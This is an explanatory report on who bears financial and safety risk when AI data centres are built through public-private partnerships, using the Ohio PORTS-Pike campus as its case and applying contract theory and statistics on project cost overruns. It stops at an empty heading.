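# Who bears the risk when AI compute is built through public-private partnerships

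## What is being built, who pays, and which risks there are

AI compute is the computing capacity on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and their power and cooling equipment. Private companies put up most of the money, but governments now help by buying computing time in advance, lending, guaranteeing loans made by others, taking shares, forgoing taxes, and supplying land, permits or electricity. Officials and companies often call these arrangements public-private partnerships (PPPs). Each arrangement affects who loses money if the data centre opens late, stands empty or goes out of date.

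In *GPU infrastructure* (July 2026), Clifford Chance, a law firm that works on these deals, says the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are on course to invest more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The firm expects data-centre investment worldwide to reach $6–7 trillion by the end of 2030. Single contracts have grown too. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026), an AI finance newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, lists a SpaceX lease of AI chips for up to $51.3 billion among the year's closed deals.

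### One data centre and its parties

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity at the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. The industry measures data centres by the electricity their computers can draw, and a large campus can use as much as a small city. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the site, partly on private land and partly on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant that belongs to the federal government. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction should run to 2032. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

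In most PPPs, the project is owned by a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that sponsors create to own that one project and borrow for it. The World Bank's *Finance Structures for PPP* explains that under "non-recourse" terms, lenders can collect only from the project, not from its sponsors. Debt often makes up 70 to 95 percent of the funding. AI companies also use SPVs. For example, an SPV, rather than Meta, issued more than $27 billion of debt for a Louisiana data centre that Meta is developing with the investment firm Blue Owl.

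Lenders to an SPV closely examine whoever has promised it income. That promise is usually an off-take contract, a commitment to buy a facility's output for a set period. Under "take-or-pay" terms, the buyer pays even if it uses nothing, although Patrice Navarro, a partner at Clifford Chance, warns that credits for poor service can erode what the buyer owes. If lenders doubt the buyer's ability to pay, they may ask for a backstop, which is a promise by a financially stronger party to pay if the main debtor or tenant does not.

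In Ohio, the chip maker Nvidia will supply all the computing hardware, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, and provide a credit backstop for the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) reports that Nvidia might have to pay up to $105 billion.

OpenAI leases the Ohio site directly from its owner. At other sites, a cloud company acts as an intermediary, buying the chips and renting out computing time. At OpenAI's New Mexico campus, for example, the established cloud company Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, usually bought with borrowed money.

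AEP Ohio, the local electricity utility, is developing $4.2 billion of transmission lines, which SB Energy has promised to pay for. The federal Department of Energy contributes land, a federal council coordinates the permits, and Pike County is negotiating a tax exemption. In July, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) set out a similar venture in western Kentucky.

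### What counts as a partnership

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) called the Ohio project a "unique public-private partnership". Infrastructure specialists use the term more strictly. The World Bank's *PPP Online Reference Guide* notes that there is no single accepted definition, but describes such a partnership as a long-term contract for a public asset or service in which the private party bears significant risk and is paid according to its performance. The Ohio project hardly meets this definition, because OpenAI rather than a public body pays for the computing, and the lease gives no government a way to reduce SB Energy's income if the service is poor.

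AI compute fits better under a wider definition of a PPP as a long-term contract in which a private party finances, builds or runs a facility and a public body pays for it or shares its risk. Even under this definition, Ohio is a borderline case. Supplying land and quick permits exposes a government to little loss. Funding the power plants would expose it to much more, but that funding is unsettled. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) traces the gas plant to a partnership between the United States and Japan, and on 5 December Cape Fear Advisors still listed the government funding agreement for the plants as unsigned.

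In a subsidy, unlike a PPP, the state gives or forgoes money and takes on no further role. In a plain purchase, it pays for a product, such as a batch of chips or a month of cloud time, and the supplier's duties largely end on delivery. In a state-owned facility, such as a national laboratory's own supercomputer, the public carries nearly all the risk because it owns everything. *Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* (Lux, 2026) places PPPs between procurement and privatisation. The World Bank's *What PPP is Not* excludes long financial leases from PPPs because they leave the government with more of the risk than a PPP normally would.

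### Forms of public support

Public support takes many forms, which expose the state to loss in different ways. Contingent liabilities, which are costs that fall due only if some event happens, deserve particular attention because they need not appear in any budget when the government takes them on.

| Form of support | What the public body does | What it stands to lose if the project fails | Contingent liability? |
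|---|---|---|---|
| Advance purchase | Promises to buy computing time for years | Any prepayment, and capacity it was counting on | Yes, if the contract sets a termination payment |
| Grant | Pays part of the building cost | The grant | No |
| Loan | Lends to the owner | Whatever it cannot recover | Not by contract, but pressure to lend more |
| Guarantee | Promises to repay lenders if the borrower does not | The guaranteed debt | Yes |
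| Shareholding | Buys part of the company | Its stake | Not by contract, but pressure to add capital |
| Tax relief | Gives up revenue | Payments the owner had promised instead of tax | No |
| Land | Sells or leases a site | Rent, and perhaps the cost of clean-up | Possibly, for clean-up |
| Permits | Speeds up or coordinates reviews | Staff time | Only if it promised compensation for changed rules |
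| Power | Builds or funds plants and lines | The cost of capacity without a customer | Yes, if it stands behind that cost |

A government that ends a PPP contract early, or whose partner fails, may owe the partner or its lenders a large sum at once. These termination payments are easy to overlook. GI Hub, an infrastructure body that the G20 governments set up, gives them as its example of a contingent liability in a PPP contract.

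A public body can also carry risk without guaranteeing anything. In November Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for public comment that would exempt each data-centre building from property tax on real estate for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay local schools, townships and other bodies $1.5 billion. Only $120 million of that is due whether or not any building operates. The rest comes as about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, and the total assumes 17 buildings. If SB Energy built only four, the payments over the full term would total roughly $445 million. The schools therefore share the risk that fewer buildings operate than planned, although no one would record that risk as a liability.

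### The risks

A data centre can lose money or do damage in six main ways.

- Construction costs more or takes longer than planned. In July, according to local reports that Data Center Frontier cites, Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality application for the campus incomplete and asked for more on wetlands and endangered species. Since OpenAI pays only for finished capacity, delay costs SB Energy and its backers first.
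- Demand falls short. OpenAI has signed for capacity on the basis of its own projections, and it plans to pay out of growing revenue and investors' capital. Customers may want less computing in 2035 than the company now expects.
- The chips age. Lux observes that halls with air cooling and less than 15 kilowatts per rack of machines already suit AI poorly, and that a data centre may approach obsolescence within years. Lenders seem to agree. The equipment loans that Cape Fear Advisors compared, where the borrower stands behind the debt, ran for four and a half to 4.75 years, against 20 for the Ohio lease.
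- The tenant defaults. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, Nvidia would generally make up the gap between a guaranteed minimum and what a new lease or a sale brought in. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, which is worth little if OpenAI is bankrupt.
- Power does not arrive. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio can run largely on existing lines, but later phases need new plants. SB Energy plans 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, and the project now moving towards a permit covers about 2. A finished hall without electricity earns nothing.
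- Third parties suffer harm. Opponents of data centres fear higher electricity bills and heavy water use, as Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports from Ohio. SB Energy has promised to bear the full cost of grid upgrades, and OpenAI says the cooling system will recirculate its water. It matters whether they keep their word, because households and neighbours sign none of the contracts.

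### Who loses first, and what the state may owe

Losses fall on the parties in a certain order. Suppose an SPV builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion from lenders. If the tenant leaves and the site sells for $9 billion, the shareholders lose $1 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If it sells for only $5 billion, the shareholders lose all $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. The shareholders hold the "first loss", which is why they expect a higher return. The party that pays only after everyone else's money is gone holds the "last loss". A state guarantee on the loans would move the lenders' $3 billion loss to taxpayers.

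After the attacks of September 2001, the United States deliberately put the government in the last-loss position for terrorism insurance, so insurers had to absorb roughly $30 billion before the government paid anything. Last-loss promises cost little in ordinary years and a great deal in bad ones. For AI compute, losses in bad years may be very large, because many sites depend on the same few tenants and the same kind of chip and could fail together. A thin first-loss layer increases the government's risk. The World Bank advises governments to check that a special-purpose vehicle does not carry too much debt relative to its equity, because investors with little at stake may not share the public's interests.

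The standard grid for classifying the state's own exposure comes from Polackova's World Bank paper *Contingent Government Liabilities* (1998). A liability is direct if it will arise regardless, and contingent if it depends on an event that may not happen. It is explicit if a law or contract creates it, and implicit if it rests on public expectation or political pressure. The AI compute examples below are additions to hers.

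| | Direct | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Government bonds, civil-service pensions. *AI compute:* instalments due under a signed purchase of computing time | Loan guarantees, deposit insurance. *AI compute:* a guarantee on an SPV's debt |
| Implicit | Future running costs of public investments. *AI compute:* replacement chips for a public computing centre | Bank failures beyond what insurance covers. *AI compute:* rescue of an AI developer, neocloud or utility |

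Polackova thought implicit contingent liabilities were often the most dangerous, because no one can say in advance what will trigger them, how large they will be or how far the government will intervene. The World Economic Forum (2016) published a count of more than 200 episodes in 80 countries between 1990 and 2014 in which explicit or implicit contingent liabilities came due.

### Three claims about incentives

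People tend to take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of a loss, which economists call moral hazard. Polackova saw it wherever investors count on a rescue, and urged governments to announce the limits of their help beforehand. For AI compute, this worry leads to three claims that need separate evidence.

One risk is that the financing encourages operators to cut safety, which can mean two things here. The first is the physical safety of the site, including its wiring, fuel, cooling, building work and the gas plant's emissions. In Ohio this will be largely SB Energy's job. The second is the safety of the AI systems, which covers how well a developer tests its models before release, guards them against theft and misuse, and monitors them afterwards. In Ohio this is OpenAI's job. A data centre with no accidents could still run a barely tested model. Debt could plausibly weaken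 both kinds of safety, because an operator that earns money only while its equipment runs loses income when it shuts down for an inspection, and a developer that holds back a model for another month of tests still owes rent. But a finding that indebted operators have more accidents would apply directly to SB Energy's job and only by analogy to OpenAI's.

Another claim, that the financing hurries deployment, also covers both opening buildings early and releasing models early. Lenders' deadlines directly affect the building schedule. They can affect model releases only through the developer's need for revenue, and a developer competing with rivals would feel some of that pressure even without debt.

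The claim about bailouts is that public involvement creates a promise of rescue that no parliament has voted on. In Polackova's grid, this is an implicit contingent liability. Lux describes a "risk boomerang" in older PPPs, where governments hand a risk to a private partner and then take it back because they cannot let an essential service stop and the partner knows it. How far that applies to AI depends on what the data centre is used for. A government could let one that trains a company's next model shut down far more easily than one that hospitals or ministries rely on every day.

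## What contract theory predicts about risk, quality and rescue

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how the terms of an agreement affect people's conduct when others cannot observe all of it or write all of it into the contract. The claims about safety, haste and rescue are based on its models, whose conclusions apply to data centres only where the models' assumptions hold.

### Who should carry which risk

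The usual rule in infrastructure is that each risk should go to the party that can control it or bear it most cheaply. A party that controls a risk and pays for the resulting losses has a reason to prevent them, so a builder who pays for late delivery will order its transformers early. A party with a very large income, or with many unrelated projects, can absorb a loss more easily and will charge less to bear the risk.

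Control and cheap carrying often point to different parties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, put the conflict into a formula. A customer hires a contractor and ties part of the pay to a measured result that also depends on luck. Their joint gain is

benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × r × variance of the pay,

where r measures how much the contractor dislikes uncertainty. Tying pay more closely to results draws out more effort, but it also makes the pay more variable, and the contractor wants compensation for that. Where the contractor cannot influence the result at all, the customer pays this compensation and gets nothing for it.

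The compensation for bearing demand risk can be large. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2001), in *Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising*, estimated it for Chilean toll roads, assuming that operators can't control traffic. Under a fixed 20-year contract and middling assumptions about traffic and firms' risk aversion, the premium was about a third of the construction cost. Across all their assumptions, it ranged from 17 to 65 percent. Traffic can fall far short of forecasts, as it did on a toll road near Washington that carried 8,500 vehicles a day after two consultancies had forecast 35,000.

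If only the cost of bearing risk mattered, governments would carry nearly all of it. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, finds it hard to imagine a better borrower or insurer than a government that can tax, so he rejects cheap private finance as a reason for PPPs. The case for private risk-bearing therefore has to rest on control.

For AI compute, construction risk fits the rule well. In Ohio, SB Energy controls the building work and is the first to pay for delay. Demand risk also suits the tenant better than traffic risk suits a road operator, because an AI company sets its own prices and designs its own products. The risk that chips lose value is harder to assign. Nvidia has some control over it because it decides when its next generation goes on sale, yet its Ohio backstop covers land, power and buildings. Governments control permits and their own rules but have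 little influence over whether customers want a company's models, so the only argument for a public guarantee against weak demand is that governments can bear the risk cheaply.

### How a guarantee gets a bad project built

Suppose a data centre costs 100, and its owners finance it with 80 of debt and 20 of equity. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, and nobody charges interest. The site returns 120 with probability 0.7 and 30 otherwise. Its average return is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 30 = 93, which is less than it costs, so it isn't worth building.

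Without a guarantee, no one builds the site. If it returns only 30, the lenders take all of it. To recover their 80 on average, they need a repayment D in the good case such that 0.7 × D + 0.3 × 30 = 80, so D is about 101. The owners then keep about 19 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, an average of 13 on an outlay of 20.

If the state guarantees the debt free of charge, the lenders are certain to be repaid and ask for only 80. The owners keep 40 in the good case, or 28 on average, so they build. In the bad case, the state pays the 50 of debt that the site does not cover.

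| On average | No guarantee | Free public guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment the lenders require | 101 | 80 |
| What the owners get back for their 20 | 13 | 28 |
| Owners' gain or loss | −7 (so they do not build) | +8 |
| State's gain or loss | 0 | −15 |
| Gain or loss for everyone together | 0 | −7 |

Moral hazard arises when the owners can choose between projects. Suppose they could build a plainer site that also costs 100 but returns 105 for certain, which is 12 more than the risky site returns on average. Under the guarantee, the owners would still choose the risky site, because it leaves them 28 on average and the plain one leaves them 25. Less equity strengthens this incentive. With 90 of guaranteed debt and 10 of equity, the owners of the risky site gain 11 on average and the state loses 18.

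The problem is the price of the guarantee. If the state charged 15, its average cost, the owners would lose 7 and stay away, but at any fee below 8 they would still build. Covering only part of the debt is a weak safeguard, because in this example the owners go ahead once the state covers more than about 38 percent of the lenders' shortfall. If the state wants the site anyway, perhaps because it values computing capacity on its own soil at more than 7, it could pay a grant of 7 instead. That would be just enough for the owners to build, since they would put in 13 and expect 13 back. The free guarantee costs the state 15 on average, about twice as much, for the same building.

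Some of the example's assumptions favor its conclusion. Real lenders are cautious, and a project worth building can fail to get financing on fair terms, in which case a guarantee could help. The example also assumes that everyone knows the 0.7 probability, but nobody knows such odds for a real campus. In Ohio, the main known backstop comes from Nvidia, so its shareholders bear the loss. A supplier that profits from the chips may find a backstop worth its expected cost even if the site itself loses money.

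### Quality that the contract leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company. Their main example is prisons. They assume that contracts are incomplete, because no one can list in advance everything that good service requires. The facility's owner decides anything the contract doesn't cover.

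A manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(e) and lowers quality by b(e). Improving quality adds β(i), net of what it costs. Write c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort, and b′ and β′ likewise. The best result for everyone together requires

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1,

so that the last unit of effort brings back exactly what it cost.

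A private owner can cut costs without asking permission. The owner keeps the savings while the government bears the loss of quality, b, so the owner ignores b and cuts too far, to the point where c′(e) = 1. To profit from better quality, the owner must negotiate a higher price with the government. Hart and colleagues assume that the two split the gain equally, so the owner invests too little in quality, stopping where ½β′(i) = 1. A public manager needs approval for either kind of change, and the government can replace the manager and keep some of the benefit, so public managers do too little of both. In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse. Public ownership does better when cost cutting seriously damages quality and private owners have no great advantage in improving it.

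Other economists dispute parts of this. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, argue that ownership should go to whichever party values the benefits more, even if the other party makes the main investment. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects to the assumption that public managers are easier to replace and attributes their weak incentives to looser budgets. Neither objection affects the narrower point that an owner who keeps the savings from cutting costs but doesn't bear the resulting damage will cut too much.

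Hart and colleagues point out that competition can solve the problem if customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, because poor work then lowers the price a supplier can charge. A ministry that rents computing time can measure speed and hours of service, but will find it harder to judge how well the supplier protects the ministry's data. It can change supplier if its software is not tied to one. Customer choice does not protect people who aren't customers, such as a neighbour who breathes the exhaust of a gas plant or someone harmed by a criminal using an AI model.

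Hart later applied the model to PPPs, whose key feature he took to be that one party both builds the facility and provides the service. A builder can invest in sound construction, which improves the service and lowers running costs, and in savings that make the service worse, such as an electric fence that lets a prison employ fewer guards. A builder that also runs the facility makes both kinds of investment, while one that only builds makes neither because it has no stake in the running costs. Combining the two jobs therefore works well when the government can specify the service but would struggle to specify the building, and separate contracts work better in the reverse case. Hart tentatively suggests that PPPs suit hospitals better than prisons or schools.

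By this test a data centre suits a combined contract, since a tenant can specify the megawatts, the temperature and the permitted minutes of interruption. SB Energy will have to deal with any problems in the wiring it installs. But the combined contract covers only the building. The safety of an AI model is much harder to specify in a contract, and in Ohio the tenant decides whether a model is safe to release.

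### Effort moves to what the customer measures

The prison owner neglects quality because no contract mentions it. A contractor may also neglect quality because the contract rewards something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor who divides limited attention among several tasks. In their model, paying for a task that the customer can measure draws attention away from the others. They cite the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested material and stop encouraging curiosity and careful writing. Workers paid by the piece may likewise wear out the machines.

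In contract theory, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even if the customer could measure some of the work perfectly.

In a building contract, the delivery date is much easier to measure than the competence of the night staff or the quality of the joints behind a wall. When rent starts only on completion, as in Ohio, the model predicts that a hurried contractor will prioritise the date and skimp on the rest. Inside an AI developer, the release date and revenue are likewise easy to see, but the thoroughness of testing is not.

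All this depends on the tasks competing for the same people and equipment. If a separate team tests models, with its own budget and computing time, pressure to release need not reduce its testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of separation, with one worker doing the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another doing the rest. A public body could apply it by paying a site inspector a fee that does not depend on the opening date. It could also forbid a hall to open without the inspector's signature, since in their model a restriction can replace a reward.

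### An operator with little to lose

Making a company pay for the harm it does gives it a reason to be careful, but no company can pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. A utility with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, although it would not if it had to bear them all. It may then also spend too little on safety. In the model, an injurer with very small assets takes no care, and above that level, care rises with wealth.

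A heavily indebted special-purpose vehicle comes close to this by design. Suppose such an operator is about to open a data hall, and one more round of tests would cost it 5 in delay but cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident would do 200 of harm to other people, so the tests would prevent 0.04 × 200 = 8 of expected harm and are worth doing. But an operator with only 40 to lose would save just 0.04 × 40 = 1.6 by testing, so it skips the tests. It would need at least 125 at stake to test voluntarily.

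PPP contracts can help by treating safety tests as a relief event, which is an event that excuses delay, so the operator pays no penalty. Suppose late penalties make up 4 of the 5 that testing costs the operator. With relief, testing costs the operator 1 and saves it 1.6, so it tests. The public body gives up 4 in penalties, and the public avoids 6.4 of expected harm that the operator could not have paid for. An operator that is late for some other reason will want to call the delay a safety test, so the clause needs a safeguard, such as granting relief only for tests that an independent inspector has ordered.

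These calculations assume that the delay doesn't reduce the operator's 40. Shavell makes a similar simplification and notes that money spent on care would reduce what victims can collect. The simplification hardly matters here, because testing saves the operator 1.65 if it pays the 5 in cash.

The liability rule matters more. The figure of 125 assumes strict liability, under which the operator pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, the operator pays only if it failed to take proper care. An operator that tests is therefore not liable, and it would test with only 100 at stake. Shavell proves that this holds generally in his model, although MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the comparison between the two rules changes when care costs money.

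Compulsory insurance would work in the example if the insurer could see whether the operator tests. Full cover would cost 10 without the tests and 2 with them, so the operator would save 8 by spending 5. If the insurer cannot see whether the operator tests, the premium is the same either way and nobody tests, including richer operators who would have tested if uninsured. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) discusses this weakness again, alongside the main drawback of requiring a minimum level of assets, which is that it excludes some firms with few assets. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but would do $100,000 on average. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would exclude firms willing and able to cover the average.

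Lawmakers can also extend liability to a parent company, which helps if the parent has money and can control the operator. Safety regulation can directly make operators take more care, as far as the regulator knows what to require, but it does not charge them for the accidents that still happen.

Public guarantees have no clear effect on any of this. They let owners put in less equity, which leaves them with less at stake, but they also raise the value of that equity. In the earlier example, the owners' stake is worth 28 with the guarantee and 13 without it, so an accident that closed the site for good would cost them more with the guarantee.

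### The builder is often not the developer

The models of care and quality assume that the company holding the contract also controls the conduct that matters. This fits a toll road or a private prison reasonably well. In AI compute, one company often holds the contract while another controls the conduct, as in Ohio, so penalties and relief events in the building contract affect the developer only through its rent and the date it gets its computers.

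If the second example involved a developer instead of the site operator, and the 5 were a month of rent and lost sales, the developer would usually run the tests because it has far more than 40 to lose. The answer changes when the accident is rare and very large. If the tests cut the chance of a loss of 50,000 from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, they prevent 200 of expected harm. But a developer worth 500 can't lose more than that, so the tests save it only 2, which is less than the 5, and it skips them. It would do so even if it had never borrowed anything, though debt can lower the size of accident at which this problem begins.

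The separation also limits the remedies. To give a developer relief for testing, its landlord would have to forgive rent, but the landlord has its own lenders to repay. A government has direct influence only where it buys from the developer, for example through a contract for AI services that excuses delays caused by safety tests. Public support for the landlord may also ease the pressure on the developer if cheaper borrowing leads to lower rent.

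Some projects don't divide the roles this way. Meta, for example, is helping to develop the Louisiana data centre and also makes AI models. The contract theory models apply more directly when the two roles are more closely linked.

### Why a creditor pays twice

Borrowers can expect a rescue even without a written guarantee. In the socialist economies that the economist János Kornai studied around 1980, firms knew that the state would cover their losses and gave little attention to profit. A borrower has a soft budget constraint when it expects to be rescued and therefore does not treat its budget as binding. Most explanations of such rescues were political, such as governments' fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that lenders who care only about profit can also end up rescuing borrowers.

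In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and a lender cannot tell them apart at the start. Suppose each period costs 100 and a finished poor project returns 150. A lender that knew a project was poor would refuse to fund it, since it would spend 200 to get 150. But once the lender has spent the first 100, spending another 100 brings in 150 and cuts its loss from 100 to 50. The owner of a poor project gains personally if it is finished and loses if the lender stops it halfway. The owner knows the lender will pay again and so applies for the loan.

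The lender would do better if it could commit in advance to stop lending, and spreading credit among several lenders has a similar effect. If the original bank has no money left and must bring in another, it has to share the proceeds, so it supervises the project less carefully. Suppose this lowers the expected return to 90. Nobody will lend a second 100 to get 90 back, and owners of poor projects, foreseeing this, don't apply. But good projects that are slow to pay also lose their funding.

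Half-built data centres closely match the premise about sunk costs. A state that has already lent money or bought shares resembles the single large lender, and Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem is greater if that lender cares about society as a whole rather than profit. Land, buildings and grid connections will probably be worth nearly as much after a year's pause, so completing them will often pay. But chips may lose so much value in that year that the second 100 would bring in only 80, so the creditor can refuse to lend it. The model therefore predicts soft budgets more for power plants and building shells than for halls full of ageing chips. It leaves out the political reasons for a rescue.

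### Low bids and renegotiation

Firms can bid below cost if they expect to gain from renegotiation, meaning changes to the price, length or duties in a signed contract. Suppose a careful firm can build a public computing centre for 100 and expects to gain 15 from later changes. It can bid 85 and break even. A rival would need 105 to build it but is better at lobbying and expects to gain 25, so it can bid 80. The rival wins, and the public ends up paying 105.

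*Soft Budgets and Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2009) explains why governments renegotiate. Accounting rules often keep PPP investment out of official spending figures, so a government that has reached its spending limit can reopen a contract, ask for more work and leave later governments to pay. The model predicts that firms bid low and expect to break even through renegotiation, that renegotiation both makes up for the low bid and pays for extra work, and that many renegotiations happen early, often during construction. Chilean contracts fit these predictions, as do the 610 highway PPPs in Colombia, Chile and Peru, with 540 renegotiations among them, reviewed in *Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* (Fischer et al., 2014).

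According to the 2009 paper, the incentive to renegotiate in order to spend more disappears if governments count PPP investment as current spending. *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2019) finds that two weaker measures, spending limits set in advance and competitive bidding for the renegotiated contracts, each fail to stop governments from bringing spending forward.

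This argument requires a public buyer, which the Ohio lease lacks. OpenAI gains nothing by pushing costs onto the next government. The argument applies much better to a publicly funded computing centre, or to a power plant that a state finances for a private campus. The Pike County tax agreement falls in between. The county buys nothing, but once schools depend on payments for each building, it may struggle to refuse a request for easier terms.

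### Auctions won by the lowest present value of revenue

*Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* (Engel and colleagues, 2001) attributes much of the pressure for guarantees and renegotiation to fixed-length contracts, which leave the operator with most of the demand risk. It proposes that firms instead bid on the total revenue they want to collect, measured in present value, so money arriving later counts for less. The government announces the toll and the discount rate, and the lowest bid wins. The contract lasts until the operator has collected that sum, or indefinitely if it never does.

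A road might cost 100 and earn either 20 or 5 a year with equal probability, ignoring interest. Under a fixed eight-year term, the operator collects 160 or 40, an average of 100. A cautious firm would want a premium for that risk, and if traffic were light it would soon ask for help. In a revenue auction, the firm bids 100 and keeps the road until it has collected that amount, which takes five years if traffic is heavy and 20 if it is light.

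If the government wants the road back early, it owes the operator the winning bid minus what the operator has already collected. By contrast, when Argentina wanted to end its fixed-term airport contracts in 1997, estimates of fair compensation ranged from $40 million to $400 million. The winning bid would also make a rescue easier to see, because anyone could compare the extra payment with it. Chile used a revenue auction for a Santiago highway in February 1998.

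The main weakness, which Engel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the operator has less reason to maintain quality. If it leaves potholes unrepaired, it loses traffic but recovers the lost revenue through a longer contract. They suggest independent inspection and fines, which suit roads because anyone can check the surface cheaply.

The design also assumes that the road does not depreciate, which is badly wrong for AI chips. If the asset in the example earned 5 a year and became useless after five years, the operator would collect 25 of its 100, however long the contract ran. Revenue auctions could still suit longer-lasting parts of AI compute, such as transmission lines or the shell of a shared public computing centre. Chips would need a separate contract of four or five years. Where a project also needs public money, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2016) find that an auction for the smallest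 subsidy can leave the state paying more, on average, than the best auction would.

### Predictions that evidence can test

- Projects with free or cheap public guarantees should have thinner equity and fail more often than similar projects without them. Guarantees priced at their expected cost should show little of this.
- Operators with few assets relative to the harm they could do should have more accidents. The gap should narrow where insurers or inspectors can observe how careful they are.
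- Contractors facing heavy penalties for lateness should cut back on unmeasured work as the opening date approaches. Contracts that excuse delay for safety tests should produce more tests.
- AI developers with large fixed bills for computing should test for less time before release. A fair comparison needs developers that face the same rivals but owe different amounts.
- Winning bids for public contracts should often lie below cost, with price increases bunched in the construction period. Both should be rarer where governments record PPP investment as spending straight away.
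- Creditors should rescue a loss-making project when finishing it returns more than the remaining cost, and one large creditor should do so more often than many small ones. If governments also rescue projects that are not worth finishing, the cause is more likely to be politics or dependence on the service.

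## Statistics on cost overruns, delays and demand in large projects

Contract theory explains why a contractor might bid low or count on a rescue, but a public body weighing a guarantee also needs to estimate how often large projects cost more than planned, open late or attract too few customers, and by how much. AI data centres are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from roads, power stations and software.

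### How often large projects keep their promises

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has the largest collection of project results. It began with 258 transport projects and now covers more than 16,000 projects of 25 types in 136 countries. A little under half of the projects kept to their budget, and about 8.5 percent kept to both budget and schedule, according to his co-author Dan Gardner in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Only 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits, according to passages from their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that Friedemann reproduces in *Why large projects fail*.

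These shares don't distinguish a project that runs 1 percent over budget from one that costs three times its budget, so the average overrun for each project type is more informative. After inflation, the average was 1 percent for solar plants, 120 percent for nuclear power plants, 157 percent for the Olympic Games and 238 percent for nuclear waste stores. Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, whereas the builder of a nuclear plant fits custom parts together on one site and sells no electricity until all of them work.

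Data centres are not among the 25 types. Their halls repeat one design, which should make their risks closer to those of solar farms, but a campus that needs its own power station also takes on the risks of building one. A Boston University study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries found that more than 60 percent exceeded their planned construction cost (pv magazine, 2025).

### Why averages mislead

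*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average cost overrun of 27 percent across 1,471 information technology (IT) projects. That average hides much larger overruns in one project in six, which went over budget by 200 percent on average and took almost 70 percent longer than planned.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the sample to 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom-of-information requests, and the rest from companies. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but a small number of very large overruns raised the average to 1.8 times the estimate.

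The large overruns followed a power law, meaning that extreme results become rarer only slowly. Above twice the budget, the chance that a project's cost exceeds x times its budget is proportional to x to the power −1.3. About 41 percent of projects that reach twice their budget therefore go on to reach four times, and 12 percent reach ten times. If overruns followed a bell curve, ones that large would almost never happen.

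The exponent also determines whether past projects can supply a usable average. If it is above 1, the average stabilizes as more projects are added. At 1 or below, the average keeps rising, because eventually a new overrun outweighs all the earlier ones. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 project types and found that only IT had an exponent at or below 1. Percival, who writes a newsletter on government IT, gives the estimate as 0.92. The 2022 fit of 1.3 is above 1, so the claim that IT has no stable average is less secure than the claim that its tail is thick.

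Most of these projects were office systems such as payroll or supply-chain software. The largest overrun in the 2022 sample was a workflow program that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, which is little help to a lender assessing a $10 billion campus. The 2022 paper suggests that thick tails arise because parts depend on one another, so that one fault sets off others, and this mechanism may carry over better. A cluster of many thousands of chips with shared cooling and power has far more of these dependencies than an empty hall.

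### A forecast for one data centre

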